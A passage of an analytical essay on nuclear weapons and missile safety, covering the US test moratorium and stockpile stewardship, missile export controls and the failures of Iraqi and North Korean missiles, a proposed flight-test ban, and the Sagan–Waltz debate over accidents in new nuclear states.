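The United States carried out none of these tests. The exemption could work only if the armed services committed to deploying the upgraded warheads, and they showed little interest. The Air Force argued that the extra handling and transport needed to rebuild its bombs with fire-resistant pits would create more risk than the pits would remove, though it named the W78 as its top candidate for an upgrade. For the W88, a Defense Science Board task force estimated that an alternative warhead with recycled pits would take about five years and cost $750 million to $1 billion.

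Bush told Congress on 19 January 1993, his last full day in office, that further safety improvements to the existing stockpile would not be cost-effective. John Deutch, a defence official in the Clinton administration, said much the same in testimony that May. Both statements appear in the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002). Bush's judgment is fairly persuasive because in 1990 his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, had cited warhead safety as a reason to keep testing.

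Marsh warned that American tests under the exemption might also lead Russia to resume its own and endanger the 1995 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, since some members had made extending the treaty conditional on a test ban. Clinton extended the moratorium until negotiations on such a ban ended in 1996.

The exemption for 15 tests was less generous than it appears, because a five-year warhead programme started in 1993 would have finished after the deadline, and with Rocky Flats closed nobody could make new pits in quantity. But these obstacles don't explain why the W78 wasn't replaced. Kidder thought that after three or four tests the government could replace it with the W87, which was already in service and had all three safety features.

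In August 1995, Clinton decided to seek a treaty that allowed no nuclear yield. This excluded even the tiny one-point safety experiments Los Alamos had carried out during the earlier moratorium. The United States signed the treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999.

### Maintaining warheads without nuclear tests

The first task of *stockpile stewardship*, the programme that replaced testing, is to find faults. In 2002, inspectors were withdrawing 21 or 22 warheads of each type every two years and taking them apart. If a flaw affects a tenth of the warheads, the chance that a sample of 22 contains no flawed warhead is 0.9 to the power of 22, or about 10%, so inspectors have about a 90% chance of finding the flaw.

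The second task is to work out whether a fault or a repair matters. At Los Alamos, a powerful X-ray machine photographs mock implosions from two directions, with another material in place of the plutonium. Lasers at Livermore produce conditions similar to those in a nuclear explosion. Designers compare their computer models with these experiments and with records from more than 1,000 nuclear tests. Their computing power grew about a hundred-thousandfold between the mid-1990s and 2012.

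The National Academy of Sciences concluded in 2002 that the safety of the existing arsenal did not depend on further nuclear tests. Every primary in it had already passed one-point safety tests, and engineers could test the electrical parts as often as they liked. Kidder had found that ageing mostly makes warheads less reliable rather than less safe, and that their explosive does not become much more sensitive with age. The Acronym Institute's *US National Academy of Sciences Report on CTBT* (2002), which summarizes the Academy's findings, says that confidence in the stockpile's reliability had a better technical basis than in 1992.

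The Academy concluded that designers could not put insensitive explosive or a fire-resistant pit into a conventional primary without testing the result. They could only adapt the delivery system to carry a different design that had already been tested. Some more ambitious ideas, such as keeping the plutonium apart from the explosive until the weapon is armed, were not possible at all without testing. The Academy doubted that these would be worth the cost and the loss of reliability even if testing were allowed.

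Ten years later, the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) was more open to changes inside the nuclear package than the earlier review, which had advised against almost any. Technical understanding had improved enough for the council to treat two riskier options as credible ways to improve safety: reusing nuclear parts from other warheads and making new parts based on tested designs. The council cautioned that some upgrades would need more scientific understanding than anyone yet had.

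The council worried mainly about money, staff and old factories. When the W76 came due for refurbishment, the production complex struggled to make Fogbank, a material it had last produced in the 1990s, and didn't recertify the process until 2008. Renewed testing would not have solved that problem. Some former weapons officials still disagreed with the council's overall verdict, including Robinson, Foster and Scheber in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (2012). Foster had served on the Drell panel.

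The W78 is now on course to get the upgrade it missed in the 1990s. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which builds and maintains American warheads, plans to replace it with the W87-1, which will have insensitive explosive and a newly made pit. GAO reported a cost of $7.7–13.3 billion for a version meeting minimum safety and security requirements, and $0.9–1.5 billion more for one with enhanced features. It also doubted that the planned factories would produce enough pits on time. Preparations for pit production continue into the early 2030s, about forty years after Kidder's estimate.

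### Whether the ban left the arsenal less safe

The W76, W78 and W88 are the three warhead types that still lack insensitive explosive. All three have electrical isolation and are one-point safe, so the remaining risk is mainly that an accident could scatter plutonium.

No publicly known accident since 1992 has set off the explosive in an American warhead, let alone caused a nuclear yield, so there is no such accident to blame on the lack of testing. This is weak evidence by itself because such accidents are rare, but the earlier record helps explain it. Kidder reproduced a count of about 32 major accidents between 1949 and 1980, 84% of them involving aircraft. The rate peaked at about two a year from 1958 to 1968, when bombers routinely flew on alert with nuclear weapons. No major accident occurred between the crash of a B-52 at Thule, Greenland, in January 1968 and a Titan II missile accident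 in September 1980. Hardly any warheads had modern safety features during those twelve years, so most of the improvement probably came from keeping weapons out of the air.

At Thule, the explosive in the bombs detonated, as it had in a crash at Palomares in Spain in 1966. Kidder thought that insensitive explosive would probably have prevented both detonations, and that a rule against flying nuclear weapons in peacetime certainly would have. The National Academy of Sciences likewise called handling and transport rules the most important line of defence. The number of weapons at risk has also fallen, with the stockpile in 2009 a quarter of its size in late 1989.

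Critics of the ban can still argue that it kept a known hazard in the arsenal. Safety features had often been introduced when new warheads replaced old ones, and in 1990 Kidder expected this turnover to bring insensitive explosive to most of the stockpile. The ban made new designs much harder to certify. If testing had continued, successors to the W76 and W88 might well have had insensitive explosive by now. Handling rules are also easier to abandon in a crisis than safety features built into the warhead. Drell and colleagues made this point about the SRAM-A, which the Air Force might have put back on its bombers in a crisis, when an accident was most likely.

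Defenders of the test ban can reply that it forced the laboratories to understand their weapons better, and that officials of both parties had judged the missing upgrades not worth their cost. The evidence up to 1996 favors this view. The government chose conventional explosive for the W88 when it could still test freely, and later used none of the 15 tests it was permitted. Since 1996 the evidence has been more mixed. The ban has ruled out some upgrades, but the military's lack of demand for new warheads and the shortage of pits would have held them back anyway. The three missile warheads are probably somewhat more likely to scatter plutonium in an accident than their successors would have been, and the test ban is only part of the reason.

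### The testing order of October 2025

In October 2025, President Trump directed the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, noted that the Department of Energy tests warheads, and routinely does so without nuclear explosions. Some people expected explosive tests, while others thought the president meant missile tests. Later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary didn't clarify which he meant. Experts quoted by Losey (2025), in *Experts*, warned that full American tests would lead other countries to test too, giving them a chance to catch up in nuclear knowledge.

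As far as public reports show, the order had not led to an American nuclear explosion by early October 2026. On 30 September 2026, NNSA (2026) announced an underground explosion in Nevada, but it used chemical explosive and was meant to help detect small nuclear tests elsewhere. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connected the explosion to allegations that China is testing in secret. A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the United States was pressing China to agree to such visits.

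The order was about parity with other countries, and a test for that purpose would do little for warhead safety. According to the National Research Council, a task force that included the laboratory directors thought a very limited test meant to send a signal would take 6 to 10 months to prepare. A test with specific technical aims could take up to three years. Even a test with technical aims would not make the W88 safer unless the Navy also agreed to deploy a different warhead.

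## Missiles built under export controls and limits on flight tests

The United States' halts in nuclear testing were self-imposed, and it could end them whenever it chose. A country under export controls can't end them itself, because foreign suppliers decide what it can buy. Iraq and North Korea both deployed ballistic missiles that most suppliers didn't want them to have, and both launched enough for outsiders to count the failures.

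### The Missile Technology Control Regime

Seven industrialised countries, led by the United States, announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in April 1987. Its members, now 35, agree on guidelines and a detailed list of technology, and each applies them through its own export laws. The regime isn't a treaty and has no inspectors or penalties of its own.

*The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* (Spector, 2018) describes two categories of goods. Category I covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres or more, along with their major components. Members almost always refuse to export these, and they never export the factories that make them. Category II covers items that also have other uses, such as propellants and navigation instruments, which members decide on case by case. They have also agreed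 not to sell an item that another member has refused to sell.

The thresholds came from a Pentagon working group in 1983, according to *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a 2025 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. A specialist at Livermore had estimated that the lightest nuclear payload such countries were likely to develop would weigh 450 to 1,000 kilograms. The group chose 300 kilometres by looking at a map of Korea, the most compact region where it expected nuclear-capable missiles to spread.

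The group also proposed a limit on accuracy. Engineers measure accuracy by the *circular error probable* (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target within which half the missiles land. The group wanted to control missiles with a CEP of 10 kilometres or less, because larger misses would significantly reduce the damage that a 20-kiloton weapon did to a spread-out city. The Pentagon was therefore concerned even about missiles far too inaccurate to hit an airfield.

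The regime has no safety exemption. Category I includes guidance sets and re-entry vehicles, which largely determine whether a warhead hits its intended target, as well as the mechanisms that keep a warhead from arming too early.

### Programmes that ended

Spector lists nine successes for diplomacy based on the regime's standards. Taiwan and South Africa gave up rockets that could have served as missiles, Brazil ended two missile programmes, and Libya and several Eastern European states agreed to eliminate missiles they already had. India's long-range rockets took longer to develop. Spector adds that virtually every case was helped by outside factors, including changes of government, the collapse of the Soviet Union and the wish of many states to join the Western economy.

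At least one item on the list is doubtful. Spector credits the regime with China's decision in 1992 not to send M-11 missiles to Pakistan, but Karp, in *Stemming the Spread of Missiles*, writes that China supplied them in 1992 and 1993. Karp's broader count is more persuasive. In the late 1980s, about a dozen countries were considering intercontinental missiles, and by 2012 only four were still candidates. Karp thinks that most of the others had the technical ability to continue but stopped because the political consequences had become more serious. Alberque and Wright (2021), in *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime*, similarly conclude that the regime can delay a programme and make it more expensive, but that a state willing to pay will probably succeed.

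Condor II is the best-documented programme that ended before deployment. After losing the Falklands War to Britain in 1982, Argentina wanted a missile that could reach the islands from the mainland. Condor II was meant to carry 500 kilograms over 1,000 kilometres. According to NTI, Iraq agreed to pay more than three quarters of the cost, Egypt acted as a middleman, and about 150 West European engineers and 20 firms contributed. Bowen (1997) reports in *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* that in 1988 American intelligence concluded Iraq and Egypt were each to receive 200 missiles.

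The regime worked badly at first. West European firms kept supplying the project even though several of their governments were members. Sweden and Switzerland also had firms involved and hadn't yet joined. American prosecutors set the project back more in 1988, when they charged an Egyptian-born engineer, Abdelkader Helmy, with conspiring to export missile materials. Egypt left the project the following year. President George H. W. Bush then warned Argentina's president, Carlos Menem, that his country risked losing American credits and funding unless it stopped work. Menem told Bush in 1990 that the programme was inactive, and by 1993 Argentina was dismantling the plant and had joined the regime.

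Money was at least as important as the embargo and American pressure, to which Bowen gives most of the credit. Iraq had stopped paying by 1989, when Argentine inflation reached 40% a month, and one estimate put the cost of continuing without partners at $6.6 billion or more. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Iraq tried to complete its own version by dealing directly with many of the original contractors, and it received some equipment in 1989 and 1990. Defeat in the 1991 Gulf War ended that attempt.

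Argentina had built five Condor prototypes by 1990, but the programme ended without a real flight test and with serious guidance faults unsolved. If the partners had continued, they might have deployed up to 400 inaccurate missiles. They deployed none, so there were no accidents with deployed Condors. Export controls were only one of several causes of the programme's end, but the outcome is evidence in their favour.

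### Iraq's lengthened Scud

Iraq already had a cruder missile in service, the Soviet-made Scud-B, but its range of 300 kilometres was too short to reach Tehran. Iraqi engineers roughly doubled the range by lengthening the missile and giving it a smaller warhead, and named the new version Al Hussein. According to the Washington Institute, Iraq fired 189 Al Husseins at Iran between 29 February and 20 April 1988, and Iranian figures suggest that they killed at least 2,000 people.

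Iraq fired the missile at Israel, Saudi Arabia and neighbouring states in the 1991 Gulf War. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Iraq's Use of Scuds During Operation Desert Storm* reports that 88 came down in or near those countries. American satellites had detected 97 launches, and the other nine missiles may have failed soon after launch. If they all did, about 91% of the missiles launched got past the early part of the flight, a respectable figure for an improvised rocket.

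Many of the lengthened Scuds tumbled and broke up as they re-entered the thicker air, which changed their drag and made their landing points unpredictable. Lewis, Fetter and Gronlund (1993), in *Casualties and Damage from Scud Attacks in the 1991 Gulf War*, tried to work out where they fell. An ordinary Scud-B at full range has a CEP of about one kilometre. The evidence suggested a CEP of 4 to 7 kilometres for the lengthened version, but Israeli censorship and missing impact points ruled out a reliable estimate. Of the 17 missiles that Lewis and colleagues could place around Tel Aviv, three had warheads that didn't explode.

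The attacks killed 31 people. On 25 February, a single warhead killed 28 American troops when it hit a warehouse they were using as a barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. Lewis and colleagues attribute the low toll in Israel partly to the missile's faults, which often made it miss populated areas and hit with less force than an intact missile would have. Warning time and strong concrete buildings also helped.

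These faults are hard to blame on the regime, which was ten months old when Iraq first fired the missile at Tehran. The Soviet Union, which had supplied the original Scuds, wasn't a member. The missile broke up because Iraqi engineers had stretched an old design well beyond its intended range. Wartime haste then made it less accurate. Coalition aircraft were hunting the launchers, so crews probably rushed their alignment checks and fired from unsurveyed sites. Four of the last ten missiles aimed at Tel Aviv and Haifa fell far short, in the West Bank.

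The end of Condor II may still have mattered, since Iraq might otherwise have entered the war with a more modern missile. Whether that missile would have been safer depends on the target. An accurate missile would have spared some apartment buildings in Tel Aviv, but it might also have hit the reactor at Dimona. Iraq apparently fired three of its lengthened Scuds at the nuclear site there, and all three landed in the desert.

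### Accuracy and the choice of target

An inaccurate missile is much more useful against a city than against a military base. If misses scatter evenly around the aim point in the usual bell-shaped way, the chance of landing within a distance r is

chance = 1 − 0.5^((r / CEP)²)

In the Second World War, the German V-2, which had a larger warhead than Iraq's missile, seriously damaged brick houses up to about 57 metres away. A missile with ordinary explosive therefore has to land within roughly 50 metres of a building to damage it badly. Metropolitan Tel Aviv covered about 200 square kilometres, the area of a circle with a radius of 8 kilometres. The table applies the formula to both targets.

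| Accuracy (CEP) | Chance of landing within 50 metres of one building | Chance of landing within 8 kilometres of a city centre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 km, ordinary Scud-B | 1 in 580 | Almost certain |
| 4 km, lower estimate for Iraq's version | 1 in 9,200 | 94% |
| 7 km, upper estimate for Iraq's version | 1 in 28,000 | 60% |

If Iraq had fired all its missiles at one aircraft hangar, it could have expected every one to miss, but if it had fired them at a city, it could have expected more than half to land in the built-up area. The actual share at Tel Aviv was lower, as roughly 30 missiles caused about 13 explosions in the metropolitan area. Some missiles were duds, others probably fell in the sea, and Patriot interceptors may have destroyed a few.

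A restriction that keeps a country from buying accurate missile guidance can therefore push its planners towards civilian targets. Nuclear warheads make this worse, because they let even a missile with a CEP of several kilometres destroy much of a city. Iraq hadn't completed a nuclear weapon design by 1991, and it fired only conventional warheads at Israel.

A government with inaccurate missiles could leave them in storage rather than attack cities. Better guidance doesn't necessarily make everyone safer, because a government with accurate missiles may be more tempted to start a war by striking its enemy's weapons.

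### North Korea's failures and successes

North Korea acquired its first Scud-Bs in 1976, through Egypt, and began testing its own copies in 1984. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *North Korea Missile Launch Activity* (2023), since updated, gives these launch counts and failure rates:

| Leader | Launches | Approximate failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kim Il Sung, to 1994 | 17 | 50% |
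| Kim Jong Il, 1994–2011 | 44 | 23% |
| Kim Jong Un, from 2011 | More than 272 by the end of 2025 | 15%, up to 2023 |

Some new designs have poor records that the averages don't show. The Musudan missile has an estimated range of 2,500 to 4,000 kilometres, enough to reach American bases in Japan and perhaps Guam. North Korean engineers based it on the R-27, a Soviet submarine missile. The Musudan entered service between 2003 and 2008, but as far as outsiders know, North Korea didn't test one in flight until April 2016. CSIS's *BM-25 Musudan (Hwasong-10)* lists eight launches that year. Only one succeeded, although the two failures in October may have involved a different missile.

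CSIS gives the Musudan a CEP of 1,600 metres. This can only be an estimate of what the design should achieve, because the single successful flight went almost straight up and came down 400 kilometres away. *A Partial Success for the Musudan* (2016), published on 38 North, a website about North Korea, pointed out that such a path is a poor test of guidance and left open whether the warhead would survive re-entry on a normal flight.

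On 28 April 2017, the engines of a Hwasong-12, another new missile, failed about a minute after launch from an inland airfield. Schmerler (2018) reports in *When a North Korean Missile Accidentally Hit a North Korean City* that the missile fell on the city of Tokchon and badly damaged a group of industrial or agricultural buildings. Two launches earlier that month had also failed, but from a coastal site where the debris was more likely to fall in the sea. Engine trouble caused the Tokchon crash, but officials had chosen to launch an unproven missile over their own towns. Schmerler suggests that North Korea used new sites partly to show that its missile forces were flexible.

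The Hwasong-12 flew successfully about two weeks later. By the end of 2017, North Korea had tested a missile that could reach at least the western United States. It has since flown large solid-fuel missiles, which crews can prepare for launch faster than liquid-fuelled ones. In 2023 it put a spy satellite into orbit on the third attempt. Some of its recent claims are less certain. In January 2025, for example, Japanese and South Korean officials disputed that a new gliding warhead had manoeuvred in flight.

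### What caused the failures

The regime came too late to prevent the North Korean programme, and it didn't cut off foreign help afterwards. North Korea reportedly signed a contract with the Russian design bureau Makeyev in 1992 to build a space rocket based on the R-27. Karp cites evidence that even its Scuds and medium-range Nodong missiles relied on Russian supplies. A shortage of foreign technology probably made the Musudan worse, since its builders were altering a Soviet missile without full support from the original designers. But the shortage was only partial, and other causes explain the pattern of failures better.

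The clearest of these is haste. The June 2016 analysis from 38 North noted that the early Musudan tests came too quickly for engineers to interpret one result before the next launch. On 21 June, North Korea launched two missiles within hours. The first broke up about 150 kilometres away, and there was no time to find out why before the second launch. The analysis compared this approach to rolling a die until it gave the wanted number. In October, 38 North's *Musudan Could Be Operational Sooner Than Expected* (2016) gave a somewhat more favourable assessment, saying that the North Koreans were still testing aggressively but weren't simply repeating old failures.

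Poverty might have left the engineers with too few missiles and too little ground equipment. Sabotage is also possible. The *New York Times* reported in March 2017 that the United States had stepped up cyber and electronic attacks on the missile programme three years earlier, but no public evidence connects those attacks to a particular Musudan failure. Neither explanation fits the record of the country's older missiles well. NTI's *Reliability of Old vs New Missiles*, a chart of tests under Kim Jong Un, shows that they were very reliable compared with the designs still in development. A general shortage of money or a broad campaign of sabotage should have harmed the older missiles too, unless the saboteurs concentrated on the new designs.

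New rockets also fail often in countries with plenty of money and no embargo. RSIS (2016), a research institute in Singapore, argued that the United States, the Soviet Union and China took longer and had more failures than North Korea before making the same progress with long-range rockets. If so, the Musudan's record is weaker evidence about the effects of export controls than it first appears.

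The main question is why North Korea deployed the Musudan for years without testing it. Diplomacy may explain the start of the delay. Kim Jong Il committed to a moratorium on missile tests around 2000, the year engineers reportedly finished the first Musudan prototypes, according to the National Committee on North Korea's *North Korea's Ballistic Missile Program*. But North Korea launched 43 other missiles between 2003 and 2009. Geography was a more lasting obstacle, since a full-range flight from the site near Wonsan would have crossed a foreign country, most likely Japan, though a southward launch from North Korea's satellite centre would have avoided this. The UN Security Council also banned North Korean ballistic missile launches in October 2006, but the ban can hardly explain the delay, since the government launched other missiles anyway. North Korea put the Musudan into service before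 testing it properly, as the United States did with the W47 warhead on Polaris.

### The proposal to ban flight tests

Some arms control advocates during the Cold War wanted to make missiles less reliable. They proposed that the nuclear powers stop all test flights of ballistic missiles, which would make new types very hard to develop and slowly reduce confidence in the old ones. In *U.S. Nuclear Testing*, a Heritage Foundation paper in favour of testing, Owens describes the same argument about warheads, that an unreliable stockpile makes a disarming first strike less likely.

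The argument rests on the fact that a country can retaliate even if only some of its missiles work, while a first strike has to destroy nearly all of the enemy's weapons, because the few that survive could destroy the attacker's cities.

Suppose an attacker aims two missiles at each of 100 targets, and each missile works with probability p. A target survives only if both missiles fail, so

expected survivors = 100 × (1 − p)²

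One target survives at 90% reliability, and 16 survive at 60%. Suppose the other side has 50 missiles left to retaliate with. It delivers 45 warheads at 90% reliability and 30 at 60%. The drop in reliability multiplies the number of surviving targets by 16 but reduces the retaliation by only a third, and 30 nuclear warheads are still more than enough to deter almost anyone.

The proposal looks worse when the two sides lose reliability at different rates. In the next table, each of the 100 targets is a single enemy missile, and the defender launches the missiles that survive.

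| Attacker's reliability | Defender's reliability | Defender's missiles that survive | Warheads delivered in retaliation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
| 60% | 60% | 16 | 9.6 |
| 90% | 60% | 1 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 90% | 16 | 14.4 |

If both sides fall to 60%, a first strike becomes much less attractive, but if only one does, the other has less to fear from attacking than it did before the ban. A country with hundreds of past tests and a mature design would keep its confidence for longer than a rival with a new missile, so the side that least needed restraining would find the ban easiest to accept. Neither side would know the true reliability of the other's missiles, and each might assume the worst.

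An attacker could also compensate by using more missiles. At 60% reliability, five missiles per target bring the expected number of surviving targets back down to about one, but this takes 500 missiles instead of 200. A flight-test ban without a limit on missile numbers could therefore encourage larger arsenals, with more weapons to guard and maintain.

The calculation assumes, often wrongly, that missiles fail independently. Many W47 warheads, for example, shared the same fault, corroded safing devices. If 60% is the chance that a design works at all, rather than the chance that each missile works, an attacker has a 40% chance of destroying nothing, which should frighten any planner. But the defender also has a 40% chance of being unable to retaliate, and an enemy who learned of the fault might decide that a first strike was safe.

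A ban on flight tests could also make accidents more likely, because crews would have to handle and perhaps launch missiles that nobody had flown in their current form, or whose parts had aged since the last flight. A missile that veers off course in a war could hit a neutral country. But flight tests are dangerous too, and a ban would have spared Tokchon if North Korea had observed it. Missiles in storage hurt people mainly through fuel leaks, fires and mistaken launches, and engineers can study many of the causes on the ground.

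A ban on flight tests would be easier to enforce than most arms agreements, because satellites can detect the heat of a launch. The main difficulty is that space rockets use much the same engines and guidance as long-range missiles, so a government could gather a good deal of test data while claiming to launch satellites. A ban that covered space rockets as well would close this gap, but it would impose a much greater burden, and few countries would accept it today. A ban also wouldn't necessarily keep new missiles out of service. North Korea, for example, deployed the Musudan without any known test flight.

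### The BrahMos launch of 2022

If denial of foreign technology were the main cause of missile accidents, countries with good access to it should have few. India has such access, so its record is a partial test. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew into Pakistan and came down near the town of Mian Channu. It was unarmed and killed nobody. India initially blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. After an inquiry, it dismissed three air force officers in August for departing from standard procedures.

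An Indian–Russian joint venture makes the BrahMos, and India had been a member of the MTCR since 2016. Its engineers had foreign partners and could test the missile as often as they liked, but the accidental launch still happened because the crew's procedures had failed. The missile's reliability probably increased the danger, since a cruder one might have crashed on Indian soil. The BrahMos flew well over 100 kilometres into Pakistan, a nuclear-armed rival whose officers had to judge within minutes whether it was an attack.

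One accident can't show that access to technology makes no difference. India was itself a target of the regime in the 1990s, and nobody knows how many similar mistakes more isolated countries have concealed. But foreign parts and advice would do little to prevent this kind of accident unless they came with better training and stricter rules for handling live missiles.

### Changes to the regime since 2025

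The United States recently loosened how it applies the regime, for reasons unrelated to accidents. For years it had been stricter than the guidelines required, refusing most Category I exports even to close allies and discouraging new space rockets in other member states. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration allowed more case-by-case approvals of missiles, drones and space rockets for partners with strong export controls, but kept the ban on exporting missile factories. Wilson and Swope (2025), in *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform*, welcomed the change but noted that the government hadn't published a list of eligible countries.

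In September 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would review exports of certain drones as it does those of fighter aircraft, without the regime's strong presumption of refusal. The CSIS paper on the regime called this far too modest and proposed a presumption of approval for close allies. It argued that American refusals had encouraged Turkey, South Korea and Israel to build up their own industries and had opened the market to China, which doesn't attach the same conditions to its sales. If so, refusing a sale can leave the buyer with a similar weapon and less supervision of its use. The argument is plausible for drones, which many countries now make, but weaker for long-range ballistic missiles, which few countries will sell.

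None of these changes would give safer parts or better advice to the governments whose missiles have failed most visibly. North Korea now supplies missiles to Russia, which is still a member of the regime. American officials have said they expect Russia to share advanced space technology in return. That help might well make North Korean missiles more reliable and accurate, but it would also give North Korea more of the capability the regime was meant to deny it.

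## The safety of nuclear weapons developed in secret

Outsiders know much less about a country's warheads than about its missile launches. A government that builds a nuclear weapon in secret can hide the weapon's design, storage and accidents from foreign experts and most of its own officials.

Scott Sagan lists this secrecy among five reasons to expect more nuclear accidents in new nuclear states than in the old ones. The list appears in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, his debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, first published in 1995.

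### Sagan's five reasons

The first reason is that some new nuclear states lack the money and organisation to produce good mechanical safety devices or safe designs. Their weapons therefore start out cruder than those of richer states and stay crude for longer.

Most of the newer nuclear states hid their programmes because they feared the diplomatic consequences of going public. Sagan names Israel, South Africa, possibly North Korea, and India and Pakistan until 1998. People in a hidden programme know little about one another's work, so safety monitoring is patchy, and without public debate nobody challenges narrow military or bureaucratic interests. A hidden programme also can't carry out full-scale nuclear tests, which makes it harder to develop safe designs. South African engineers judged that their first, untested device was "an unqualified design" and couldn't meet the safety, security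 and reliability standards they were then developing. Their judgement supports Sagan's point about testing, but it also shows that people in a secret programme can set themselves strict standards and notice when they fall short.

Third, new nuclear states tend to be located near their enemies. In the early Cold War, the superpowers had hours to decide whether a warning of attack was real. That time fell to about thirty minutes in the 1960s and to less than ten in the 1970s, when they already had decades of practice. India and Pakistan share a border, as do the two Koreas, so they have had very little time to decide from the start.

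The fourth reason is that a leader who fears being killed in a surprise attack may let junior commanders use nuclear weapons without further orders. Saddam Hussein gave officers of a special security force this kind of authority over biological and chemical weapons in the 1991 Gulf War. They controlled 25 missiles with biological warheads and 50 chemical warheads, and were to fire them at Israel if they believed that Baghdad had suffered a nuclear attack. They might have inferred an attack just from losing contact with the capital. During the same war, American aircraft hit an ammunition bunker near Basra, and the explosion was so large that Soviet and Israeli officials asked Washington about it.

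Sagan's last reason is domestic unrest. Rival factions might fight over a nuclear base, unhappy staff might sabotage equipment, or officials might move weapons in a hurry. In 1966, during China's Cultural Revolution, Marshal Nie Rongzhen ordered a missile with a live nuclear warhead to be fired 800 kilometres across the country, partly to protect the weapons programme from political radicals.

| Reason | Does it follow from nonproliferation pressure? |
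| --- | --- |
| Lack of money and organisation | Mostly not, though embargoes raise costs and cut off advice |
| Secrecy and the lack of full tests | Largely, though fear of attack also contributes |
| Nearby enemies | No |
| Fear of an attack on the leadership | Only indirectly, if controls keep the arsenal small and vulnerable |
| Domestic unrest | No, unless sanctions help to cause it |

So most of the five reasons would still apply if every government were free to buy and test what it liked. Sagan discusses foreign advice separately from these reasons. The United States could share methods for guarding storage sites, screening staff and making warheads safer. Sagan favours this where the help doesn't also make the weapons quicker to use. But he warns that it could backfire if a new nuclear state concluded that it could safely keep a large arsenal on high alert, which would be a case of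 risk compensation.

### Iraq's unstable bomb design

Sagan's main evidence for the first reason is a United Nations inspector's remark about the bomb that Iraq was designing before the Gulf War. The inspector said that the bomb "could go off if a rifle bullet hit it" and didn't want to be nearby if it fell off a desk. *Building Saddam Hussein's Bomb*, Gary Milhollin's 1992 article in The New York Times Magazine, quotes the remark without naming the inspector.

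In the design, ordinary explosive would squeeze a ball of weapon-grade uranium at the bomb's centre. A chain reaction can grow once enough uranium is packed closely together. The inspectors said the Iraqi design used so much uranium that the bomb would always have been on the verge of going off. This probably also made it easier to detonate on purpose. One UN official was sure it would work if Iraq built it to the specifications, so the bomb might have met the "always" half of the always/never rule while badly failing the "never" half.

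Even a premature explosion would have been serious. The article put the minimum blast at a fiftieth of the full yield. The full yield was at least 20,000 tons of TNT, so the minimum was about 400 tons, far above the official American threshold for a nuclear detonation.

Iraq never built a nuclear bomb. It had begun producing weapon-grade uranium but never came close to having enough for one. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it also started a crash programme to use reactor fuel that was under international safeguards, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* estimates that this might have yielded one or two weapons, but no sooner than 1991. The Gulf War began before Iraq could finish a weapon, and inspectors then uncovered and dismantled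 most of both programmes.

The remark therefore describes documents rather than a weapon that anyone handled. By May 1990 the Iraqis had worked through five versions of the design, cutting the weight from about one ton to half a ton so that it would fit on a missile. They might have made later versions safer, or kept the core apart from the explosive until it was needed. The article also argued for tougher inspections and export laws and predicted, wrongly, that Saddam Hussein would probably still get the bomb.

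Iraq produced a dangerous weapon design even though it had money and plenty of foreign equipment. It bought machines in large quantities and often ordered two of anything important. Export controls had not cut it off from foreign suppliers. The New York Times Magazine listed German furnaces, a Swedish-Swiss press, a Japanese computer and Japanese high-speed cameras. In 1989, three Iraqis attended a detonation conference in Oregon that the US government had paid for. None of these suppliers was offering help with warhead safety, so Iraq may still have lacked that knowledge. The design may also have been dangerous because its engineers put yield and weight first.

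### Waltz's case for confidence

Waltz expected new nuclear states to look after their weapons. They have "every incentive" to do so, because they would face retaliation if one of their warheads accidentally struck another country. Every nuclear state has gone through a period with crude forces and kept control of them, including the United States and the Soviet Union when their relations were at their worst. Waltz saw no reason why newer nuclear states should find it harder.

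Fear of retaliation gives governments a good reason to prevent an accidental launch. It does less to prevent a fire in a country's own storage bunker, although any government would also want to avoid that.

Sagan replied that large organisations handle the warheads, and the people in them have careers, budgets and reputations to protect. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rigged their missiles so that they could launch them on their own. When investigators arrived, someone altered the evidence to keep higher authorities from finding out. Safety measures can also create new dangers. The Strategic Air Command kept a bomber circling over the radar station at Thule, Greenland, to check whether a lost signal meant a Soviet attack. The bomber carried nuclear weapons, so a nuclear explosion in a crash like the one there in 1968 would have looked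 like a Soviet attack.

These examples are convincing evidence that national incentives don't guarantee safe handling. But they come from a rich country that could test its weapons freely, so they are weak evidence about the effects of restrictions. The other established nuclear powers also had flawed safeguards. In *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013), Bruno Tertrais describes British bombs, in service until 1998, that crews armed with a bicycle lock key. In France, President de Gaulle expected his commanders to recognise his voice when he gave the order to fire. American inspectors in 1960 found a single 18-year-old with a carbine guarding nuclear weapons in Europe.

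Even the evidence for Sagan's fifth reason comes largely from the older nuclear states. Besides the Chinese missile, it includes a French test in Algeria in 1961, which officials rushed during an attempted coup, and the hurried removal of Soviet warheads from unstable regions in 1991.

*Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate* (Knopf, 2002) suggests that the two theories are compatible. Most governments behave sensibly most of the time, as Waltz expected, but organisations sometimes fail in the ways Sagan describes. These exceptions matter more to policymakers. As Peter Feaver noted about deterrence, a theory could correctly predict peace 99.5% of the time, and the remaining 0.5% would still be far too dangerous.

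### Small arsenals in pieces

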